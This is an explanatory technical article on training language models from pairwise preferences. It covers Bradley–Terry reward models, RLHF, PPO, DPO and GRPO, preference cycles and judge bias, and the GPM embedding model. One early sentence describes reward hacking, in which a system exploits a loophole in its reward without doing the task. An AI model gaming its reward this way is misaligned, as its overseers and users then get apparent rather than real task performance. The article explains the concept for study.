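# Reinforcement learning from general preference signals

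## What does reward-based RLHF do?

Reinforcement learning from general preference signals is a family of methods for training language models on judgements that compare one response with another. They developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. Standard RLHF also starts from comparisons, but it converts them into a reward, one number for each response, and trains the model to maximise the reward. General-preference methods skip this conversion, and how much that matters depends on what information it discards.

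Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward, which a designer usually specifies in advance. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy traffic. It also describes reward hacking, a common result of a poorly specified reward, in which the system finds a loophole that earns reward without doing the task. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative judgements instead, such as which of two behaviours is better. This approach suits language because no formula measures whether an answer is helpful, but a reader can usually pick the better of two answers.

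The recipe that later work built on has three steps. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on instructions paired with good answers, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model against that reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used roughly 10,000 instruction examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Recipes have since grown considerably, and RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program to check the answer to a mathematical problem instead of relying on human preferences.

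### From comparisons to a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each with some probability given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. This distribution is called a policy in reinforcement learning. RLHF treats the whole response as a single action, with one reward at the end. Everything below concerns one prompt at a time, so the notation mostly omits x.

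Developers collect labels by sampling two responses to the same prompt, usually from the instruction-tuned model, and asking a judge which is better. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Judges disagree with one another, so it makes sense to treat each label as a random draw. The preference probability P(y≻y') is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y'. The dataset contains only the draws, so estimating this probability for new pairs requires a model of how preferences arise.

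RLHF normally uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden positive strength, and the chance that y wins is its share of the two strengths combined. With the strength written as exp(r(y)), the formula becomes

P(y≻y') = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))] = σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function and r(y) is the reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

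The reward model is typically a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the final hidden state into a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards under which the labels they actually collected are most probable. That amounts to minimising

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))],

with the average taken over the dataset. A pair with equal rewards contributes a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13, so the pressure falls mainly on pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order. Suppose that many judges compared the same two responses and 73% of them chose y. The loss on that pair would be lowest at a gap of log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. A unanimous verdict has no such minimum, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. According to Lambert, the most common practice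 is to train for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding an amount to the rewards that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the policy that training should produce. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers often shift the rewards to average zero.

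### The objective and its optimum

With the reward model fixed, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The reference policy π_ref is usually the instruction-tuned model from which training starts. The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π‖π_ref) stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate, and the weight β sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is accurate only near the responses on which it was fitted, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

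This objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Put both terms under one average:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]
 = −β E_{y∼π}[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))].

The denominator inside the logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this gives

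J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r).

Z does not depend on π, so maximizing J means minimizing the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore π_r, the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, the optimal probability of B depends on β and on B's probability under the reference policy.

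| Probability of B under the reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

At β = 1, the factor in favour of B is e, about 2.7, which barely changes a policy that almost never produced B. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, which overwhelms either starting point. In general, RLHF multiplies the reference policy's odds of y against y' by exp((r(y) − r(y'))/β). Halving β therefore has the same effect as doubling every reward. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

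The optimal policy may not preserve disagreement among judges, even when the reward model describes them perfectly. In the example, a reward gap of 1 means that 27% of judges prefer A under Bradley–Terry. If the initial policy is equally likely to produce either response, the optimal policy at β = 1 happens to reproduce that split, but at β = 0.1 it produces A only about once in 22,000 draws. With no penalty, it always produces the response with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses this outcome as preference collapse.

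### How PPO, DPO and GRPO pursue the objective

Computing Z would require summing over every possible text, so developers cannot use π_r directly. Instead, they train a network to approximate it, and much of this training uses one of three algorithms.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this. The current policy generates responses, and the reward model scores them. PPO subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the score, token by token, which makes the KL penalty part of the reward. A second network, the value function, predicts the return at each token. The advantage is the actual return minus this prediction, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Since each batch comes from a slightly older version of the policy, PPO tracks the ratio of new to old probability for each token and clips it to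 the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once the ratio has moved past that range in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to policy updates from that batch. PPO needs extra memory and more components, above all the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling. It runs the closed form backwards. Solving the formula for π_r for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. In the Bradley–Terry formula one reward is subtracted from another, so the intractable Z cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

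L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))].

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of r(y). Training reduces to ordinary classification on a fixed set of pairs, and each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. The derivation uses Bradley–Terry to cancel Z, so DPO still assumes a reward model even though it doesn't train a separate one.

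Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the value function. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses, scores them as r_1, …, r_G, and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Every token of response i gets the advantage A_i, and the KL penalty is added directly to the loss instead of being included in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used G = 64 and β = 0.04 in its experiments.

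Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. When all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Implementations also need a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. When most but not all responses tie, only the tied responses have advantages near zero. If 63 of 64 responses score 0 and one scores 1, the 63 get an advantage of −0.13 and the single success gets +7.9. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) overlooks such exceptions when it says that giving most of a group the same score drives the advantage towards zero. The division also rescales rewards prompt by prompt, so the same β no longer restrains the model equally on every prompt, and GRPO matches the objective above only approximately. Some researchers leave the division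 out for related reasons. Lambert adds that many adaptations of this code for reasoning tasks switch off the KL penalty, so they maximise the reward alone.

GRPO uses r to score each response without reference to the others, and only then compares the scores. It can look like a comparative method already because a response does well only by scoring higher than the others in its group.

### One number per response

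A second quantity makes it easier to see what this costs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, define the preference score as the log-odds of the preference probability:

s(y≻y') = log[P(y≻y') / (1 − P(y≻y'))].

The score carries the same information as the probability, because P(y≻y') = σ(s(y≻y')), but it can be any real number. A tie scores 0, a 90% preference scores about 2.2, and swapping the two responses flips the sign. The score is defined for any pair on which judges are not unanimous, wherever their preferences come from.

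Now suppose that Bradley–Terry holds. Then P(y≻y') is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of the two strengths, and 1 − P(y≻y') is exp(r(y')) divided by the same sum. The sums cancel in the ratio, which leaves exp(r(y) − r(y')), and taking the logarithm gives

s(y≻y') = r(y) − r(y').

So under Bradley–Terry the preference score is the reward difference and nothing else.

The equation is a strong assumption about people's preferences, because it implies that scores add up along a chain: s(A≻C) = s(A≻B) + s(B≻C). If 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and judges could in principle have a separate opinion about each. Ten rewards have to reproduce all 45 scores, and only nine of the rewards are free, because adding the same constant to all ten changes no score. The clearest example of preferences that no set of rewards can fit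 is an intransitive cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Raheja and Pochhi describe the step from pairwise preferences to pointwise rewards as an approximation that discards relational information, and they note that DPO still makes this approximation. PPO and GRPO make it too when their rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model. General-preference methods drop the assumption that one number per response explains all comparisons. They use P(y≻y') or s(y≻y') as a function of two responses, and this function need not split into a difference of rewards.

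## When do human preferences fail to fit a reward?

Bradley–Terry requires the preference score for response A over C to equal the score for A over B plus the score for B over C. Real preferences can break this requirement in three ways. One person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A group's majority choices may form the same kind of cycle even though every member has a consistent ranking. Preferences without a cycle may still have strengths that no set of rewards reproduces. Cycles are the best-known objection to reward models, but strengths that don't fit arise much more easily, and they can change which response training favours.

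### Cycles within one person

The psychologist Amos Tversky described the classic case in his 1969 paper "Intransitivity of Preferences". He offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble had a slightly better chance of winning than the one before and a slightly smaller prize. Some participants ignored the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize. But they took the safer gamble when choosing between the two ends of the series, where the difference in chance was too big to ignore.

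Suppose a reader picks the better-written of two answers unless the gap in accuracy is obvious. Answer A is the most accurate and the worst written, C is the least accurate and the best written, and B lies in between on both. If the gap in accuracy is obvious only between A and C, the reader will choose C over B, B over A, and A over C. A reward that fits these preferences would have to satisfy r(C) > r(B) > r(A) > r(C), which is impossible.

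Papers on general-preference methods often treat cycles in human preferences as established. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) write in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that human judgements often violate transitivity, citing Tversky among others. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) more cautiously call intransitivity a subject of longstanding research in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Tversky chose his main participants because a preliminary session suggested that they would make intransitive choices, so his experiment shows that some people do this but gives little evidence of how many.

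A deeper difficulty is that someone who faces the same choice twice may answer differently. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that this is compatible with transitive preferences. The person may have one fixed order and make errors, or may hold several orders and use different ones for different judgements. Either can produce a cycle in the recorded choices. If a person's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with A's reward 1 higher than B's and B's 1 higher than C's, judging each of the three pairs once produces a cycle about 13% of the time. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, allowing for this variation, and found that the data from many of them are consistent with transitive preferences.

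Preference datasets for language models can do little to show whether individual people's preferences cycle. The datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per person, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. The reward model is trained on a mixture of many people's choices, which can cycle even if no individual's preferences do.

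### Cycles that come from pooling

Three judges with three different rankings are enough, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in the eighteenth century.

| Judge's ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Three judges can each rank A, B and C consistently even though two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each of these majority preferences has a score (its log-odds) of log 2, about 0.69, so the three scores add up to 2.08. The three corresponding reward differences must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, so no reward can match all three scores.

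If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69 per label, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicts the true probability of two-thirds. The effect on the policy is more noticeable than this difference in loss, because RLHF with equal rewards returns the reference policy.

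The cycle in this example persists even if the three rankings have unequal shares of the population, as long as each share is below one half (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*).

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that the reward get the order right, so that r(y) > r(y') whenever more than half of the judges prefer y to y'. Assuming no ties, they prove that such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The impossibility result above shows that a cycle rules out such a reward. Without cycles or ties, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any numbers that decrease down the ranking will serve as rewards.

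To find out whether preferences contain a cycle, it is enough to look for cycles of three. In a longer cycle, y₁ is preferred to y₂ and y₂ to y₃. If y₃ is preferred to y₁, the three form a cycle. If y₁ is preferred to y₃, dropping y₂ leaves a shorter cycle, and the argument repeats.

Liu and colleagues then ask how likely cycles are. For three responses there are six possible rankings, and when they drew the population's shares of the six at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. The number of triples grows quickly with the number of responses. If three judges each rank 20 responses in a random order, any given triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18, and there are 1,140 triples, so one should expect about 63 cycles. The general theorem is that with n responses and at least three judges, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

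1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n),

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences. They prove their result first for judges who are equally likely to hold any ranking, and then for the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. In that model, each response has a positive weight λ within fixed bounds. A judge builds a ranking from the top, drawing each next response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight.

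The theorem doesn't fully support that conclusion. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn judge ranks y above y' is λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y')), which is Bradley–Terry with reward log λ. A reward therefore describes the population of judges exactly, and cycles appear only in the majority votes of a limited panel. If the responses are fixed and their weights differ, the cycles disappear as the panel grows. The theorem gives good reason to expect cycles when a few judges rank many responses, but whether a real population has cyclic preferences is an empirical question that random rankings can't settle.

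Some preference cycles don't matter to training. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, a response that more than half of the judges prefer to any other, and the cycle among the other three doesn't change that. If judges rank responses at random, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three judges, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n.

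### Transitive preferences that Bradley–Terry cannot fit

Getting the order right is a much weaker demand than Bradley–Terry makes. Suppose that

P(A≻B) = 0.55, P(A≻C) = 0.55 and P(B≻C) = 0.95.

A beats B and C, and B beats C, so there is no cycle and A is the Condorcet winner. Ordinary disagreement could produce these numbers. Suppose A is a short answer, B and C are long ones, and C contains a mistake that leads 95% of judges to prefer B to C. If 55% of judges want a short answer above all else and 45% want a long one above all else, A gets 55% of the votes against either B or C.

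The corresponding scores are 0.20, 0.20 and 2.94. Under Bradley–Terry, s(A≻C) would have to be 0.20 + 2.94 = 3.14, which means 96% of judges would prefer A to C, but only 55% do. No rewards fit all three preferences exactly, so maximum likelihood gives an approximate fit, and the likelihood equations show which one.

With unlimited data and every pair sampled equally often, the quantity to maximise is

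Σ P(i≻j)·log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

summed over all ordered pairs of different responses. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). Collecting the terms that contain r(i) and setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ_{j≠i} P(i≻j) = Σ_{j≠i} σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The left side is the total of response i's actual win rates against the others, and the right side is the total that the fitted model predicts. Maximum likelihood thus matches each response's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against each individual response. Since the right side is larger for a response with a higher reward, the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate. A response's average win rate against a given pool is its Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, so Bradley–Terry fitted on evenly sampled pairs ranks responses by Borda score.

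In the example, the Borda scores are 0.55 for A, (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C. Solving the equations gives rewards of 0.89 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 39% |
| A against C | 55% | 71% |
| B against C | 95% | 79% |

The fitted model ranks B first, although most judges prefer A to B. RLHF amplifies this error. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.44 multiplies the odds of B against A by more than 80.

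This kind of misfit can arise even if each judge individually follows Bradley–Terry. Echenique and colleagues review earlier proofs that, when judges with different tastes contribute to one dataset, the fitted reward converges to the Borda ranking rather than the average of the judges' own rewards, however much data there is. This happens because a vote doesn't record how strongly the judge prefers the chosen response. Suppose that 30% of judges favour y by a reward gap of 5 and the other 70% favour y' by a gap of 1. On average, y leads by 0.8. But 99% of the first group and 27% of the second choose y, so it gets only 48.6% of the votes and the fitted reward ranks it below y'.

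Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each judge takes to decide, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They have tested the idea on simulated data and on choices between sooner and later payments, but not on language-model responses.

### How the sampled responses change the reward

In the example, B gets the higher reward because it beats C almost unanimously. Without C in the dataset, the only comparison left is between A and B, which A wins with 55%, so A gets the higher reward. One could defend choosing B because it wins more often than A against the responses in the pool, but the pool depends on how the data happened to be collected.

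C need not disappear altogether for this to happen. Munos and colleagues derive the likelihood equation for pairs whose two members are drawn independently from a policy π. The fitted and actual win rates then match on average over opponents from π, and the rewards follow the order of the Borda scores against π. Let C make up a share c of the sampled responses, with A and B splitting the rest equally. Counting a response against itself as a tie, A does 0.05 better than B when the opponent is A or B, and 0.40 worse when the opponent is C. A therefore comes first if

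0.05(1 − c) > 0.40c,

that is, if c is below one ninth.

Training can easily carry a model across such a threshold. An early policy makes the mistake in C fairly often, and a reward model fitted to its responses favours B. Training then makes the mistake rarer. If the developers refit the reward model to fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses, it may favour A, even though no judge's preferences have changed.

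Leaving out a pair can matter as much as leaving out a response. Pásztor and colleagues point out that in the Condorcet cycle, a dataset that compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C, yields rewards in the order A, B, C. If each ranking in the cycle is held by an equal share of judges, Bradley–Terry fits those two comparisons perfectly but predicts that 80% of judges prefer A to C, when only 33% do. Omitting a different pair gives a different response the highest reward.

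Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted reward differences depend on the sampling policy unless the preferences satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly. If the best Bradley–Terry fit gets any pair wrong, some other sampling policy over the same responses leads to different reward differences.

Munos and colleagues claim that a preference model, which takes both responses as input and is trained to match the labels on each pair, largely avoids the problem. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best prediction for each pair is the share of judges who prefer the first response. Sampling C more often adds labels on pairs that include C, but the best prediction for A against B remains 0.55. They also expect a practical benefit when training alternates with data collection, because developers could keep a preference model and add the new comparisons to it, whereas they would have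 to relearn a reward model in each round.

The paper notes that with finite data or an imperfect model, the learned preference model may still depend on the sampling, because its accuracy on a given pair depends on how much data there is near that pair. This is the normal case, since a real preference model is a neural network trained on a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. The argument also doesn't cover pairs that are never sampled. The claim is still useful, because more data brings a pairwise model closer to a fixed target, while the result a misspecified reward model converges to depends on its sampling policy.

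Even with a stable preference model, the trained policy can depend on the pool. A policy that maximises its average win rate against a fixed set of opponents will again pick B if that set contains enough of C. This is one reason to aim for the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

### How often cycles turn up

Very little of the evidence on cycles comes from people comparing language-model responses. A cycle requires at least three responses, so a dataset with two responses per prompt cannot contain one. Most of the recent measurements are of the preferences of language models acting as judges, rather than human preferences. These measurements still matter because developers increasingly use such judges to label training data.

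*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge model compares two models' answers. Each judge compared the answers of three models in pairs, in both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on which three models were involved, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. A judge who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did barely better than chance by this measure. Neither judge is among the strongest models any longer, and rates for the newest judges could well be different.

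Cycles can be concentrated in a few documents, which an average doesn't show. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four judge models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. But eight summaries form 56 triples, so a single cycle is a small share of them, and most documents had few cycles or none. On the worst document, 30% of one judge's triples were cyclic, which is more than coin tosses would give.

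Cycles also tend to cancel when verdicts are averaged over many prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the overall win rates among 20 models. The averaged win rates still departed from Bradley–Terry in milder ways. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the measured rate was 72%.

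### Noise or structure?

A common view is that cycles are mostly errors. When two responses are about equally good, a small disturbance decides which one is preferred, so three near-equal responses will often form a cycle. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency in judge models, and reports another study's finding that near-ties cause 85% to 90% of transitivity violations. Xu and colleagues likewise found that their stronger judge was least consistent when all three models were of similar quality. On this view cycles are also fairly harmless, because ranking near-equal responses in the wrong order makes little difference to quality.

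A judge model may also favour whichever answer comes first, regardless of quality. Xu and colleagues found that for GPT-3.5-Turbo, over 96% of instructions had at least one verdict that flipped when the two answers swapped places. But position bias cannot fully explain cyclic preferences. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles remained on instructions where all three verdicts held in both orders. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more cycles.

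The most direct test of the noise hypothesis uses repeated judgements. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording and order, and tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. This holds whenever choices come from one fixed score per item plus independent noise from the same distribution, as in Bradley–Terry. All seven language models violated it on all four tasks by more than sampling error could explain, even with wording and order held fixed.

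That rules out a single noisy ranking for these models, but it does not show that cycles are common. The example with 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 also violates strong stochastic transitivity, because A beats C far less often than B does, but it contains no cycle. Some of the violations were cycles, however. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

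Chawla and colleagues explain the pattern as Condorcet's paradox inside one model. They fit a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings, one of which governs each answer, and the mixture often predicts new choices better than a single ranking. They suggest that the models have learned the conflicting values of many authors. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, where human answers also required a mixture of between two and three effective rankings. But the answers of Qwen 2.5 14B and DeepSeek-R1 14B about the sizes of American cities required about three rankings, even though cities have one correct order by size and the question involves no conflicting values. Systematic misjudgement evidently produces the same statistical pattern as plural preferences.

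Developers who train on such data mostly treat cycles as a defect. *ELSPR* (2025) removes intransitive judgements from the data used to train judge models. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters cycles out of AI-generated labels, assuming they are mainly random errors, but concedes that the filter may discard valid information where intransitivity is genuine. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, accepts that human preferences are often intransitive, but still corrects or down-weights labels whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model and keeps Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation. Its curated labels agree with human judgement more often than raw human labels do, 93% against 81% on objective questions and 84% against 76% on subjective ones.

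Those gains show that the curation removes many errors, but not that the cycles were among them. A reward model is always transitive, so using one to decide which labels to correct will make the data look more transitive whether or not the judges' preferences were. Researchers can't then use the cleaned data to test whether a pairwise model would have learned something real from the labels that were replaced.

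## How can a model score pairs of responses?

A preference model takes two responses to a prompt and returns a score s(y≻y'), which need not be a difference of two rewards. The most direct way to build one is to give a language model both responses together. Such a model can represent any pattern of preferences, but its score often depends on which response comes first, and comparing many responses takes a lot of computation. The general preference embedding model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues processes each response separately, as a reward model does, but assigns it several numbers instead of one. This removes the effect of order and most of the computation, and the model can still represent cyclic preferences.

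### Reading both responses together

A joint model receives the prompt and both responses as one text. PairRM, an early example from 2023, joins the three with separators, and an extra layer on the last token predicts which response is better. In their experiments on summaries, Munos and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was an expert rater, showed it a text with two summaries, and asked for a 1 or a 2. Some newer joint models, such as J1, RM-R1 and RRM, write out their reasoning before they name the better response. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) uses these three models as points of comparison.

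A joint model's scores don't have to add up along a chain, so it can learn a cycle. But s(y≻y') doesn't have to equal −s(y'≻y) either. In most language models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can use the first response when reading the second, but not the second when reading the first. Developers shuffle the order of the responses in the training data to counter this, but Zhang and colleagues say the output remains highly asymmetric.

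Response order can have a very large effect on a joint model's score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several joint models with the responses in different orders. On PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, RRM-7B scored 75.8 or 29.6 depending on the order. At least 46% of its verdicts must have changed with the order, and the average of the two scores, 52.7, is little better than guessing. The score of one version of RM-R1-7B changed less, from 81.8 to 69.9 on another test.

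The direction of the bias varies between models. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time, while the paper's own judge model initially favoured the second. Reinforcement learning then moved the judge's average close to 50%, but the balance still varied between batches without a further correction. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Cycles are also most common among responses of similar quality.

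The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. If the model returns scores, one can instead use

½·[s(y≻y') − s(y'≻y)],

which changes sign when the responses swap places. Suppose that the model favours y by 2 when y comes first and favours y' by 1 when y' comes first. The combined score for y is 0.5, a 62% preference. Either remedy doubles the number of readings.

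That number is already high. Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K−1)/2 readings, so 8 responses need 28, or 56 if each pair is read in both orders. A reward model that scores responses separately needs only 8. For a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, pairwise comparison takes 2,016 readings, or 4,032 in both orders. Each reading is also longer because it contains two responses. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for generated images, gives this extra computation as a reason for scoring responses separately while training a policy. Developers can also compare each response with only a few others, but this makes its average win rate noisier.

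### A vector for each response

GPM has the same design as a reward model, except that the extra layer on top of the language model returns 2k numbers instead of one. We can treat these as k pairs (a_l, b_l), each a point in its own plane.

To compare two responses, GPM applies an operator R to the first response's vector and takes the inner product of the result with the second response's vector. R splits a vector's 2k coordinates into k pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). As a matrix, R has k copies of the block with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With k = 2, R turns (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) into (−b₁, a₁, −b₂, a₂).

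The inner product in one plane is ab' − ba'. GPM multiplies this by a weight λ_l(x) and adds up the planes:

s(y≻y') = Σ_l λ_l(x)·(a_l b'_l − b_l a'_l).

Swapping the responses changes the sign of every term, and a response scores 0 against itself. A function that changes sign in this way is called skew-symmetric. Position bias cannot occur, because the model never sees the two responses in any order. Other biases can survive, such as a liking for long answers. (Some published versions of the formula have the opposite sign. This makes no difference to what the model can learn, since swapping a and b in every plane reverses the sign.)

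Within a plane, ab' − ba' equals the product of the two points' distances from the origin and the sine of the angle from y to y'. So y beats y' in that plane if the shorter turn from y to y' is anticlockwise.

A second small layer computes the non-negative weights λ_l(x) from the prompt alone. Zhang and colleagues intend the planes to capture different qualities, such as helpfulness or style, and the weights to adjust how much each matters for a given prompt. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report that when they trained a GPM with three planes on a public preference dataset, the planes roughly separated helpfulness from verbosity, accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness. They add that the best k depends on the training data. The training doesn't guarantee such a division, because if two planes have equal weights, rotating all the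 vectors between them doesn't change any score.

GPM also rescales each response's vector to length 1, which keeps training stable and prevents any score from exceeding the largest weight. Once the model has processed 8 responses, scoring each of the 28 pairs takes only a few multiplications.

Training uses the reward model's loss with the score in place of the reward difference:

L = −E[log σ(s(y_w≻y_l)/T)].

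The temperature T is a constant, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1 after tuning it on validation data. (They call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight.) If the dataset records that a share p of judges preferred y, the loss for that pair becomes

−p·log σ(s/T) − (1 − p)·log σ(−s/T),

which is lowest when σ(s/T) = p. The fitted log-odds are therefore s/T, ten times the model's raw output. The examples below use T = 1, so that s is the preference score itself.

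### A cycle in one plane

One plane is enough for a cycle of three. Take λ = 2 and place the responses on a circle, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The formula gives

s(A≻B) = 2·[1·0.87 − 0·(−0.5)] = 1.73.

The scores for B over C and for C over A are also 1.73, because each step is another turn of 120 degrees. So each response beats the next with probability σ(1.73), about 85%. The best Bradley–Terry fit is again 50% for each pair.

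The plane can also represent a ranking. If all the points lie within half a circle, the one furthest clockwise beats all the others, the next beats all but the first, and so on. No cycle can form. Training determines how far the responses spread around the circle.

### How Bradley–Terry fits in

Bradley–Terry is a GPM with one plane, a weight of 1 and vectors of the form [r(y), c], where c is the same non-zero constant for every response. The score is then

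s(y≻y') = r(y)·c − c·r(y') = c·(r(y) − r(y')),

and c = 1 gives the usual formula. The points lie along a straight line, all on the same side of the origin, which is why no cycle can form.

This form conflicts with the rescaling to length 1. Points on a straight line have different lengths, and dividing each vector [r, 1] by its length changes the score to

(r − r') / √[(1 + r²)(1 + r'²)].

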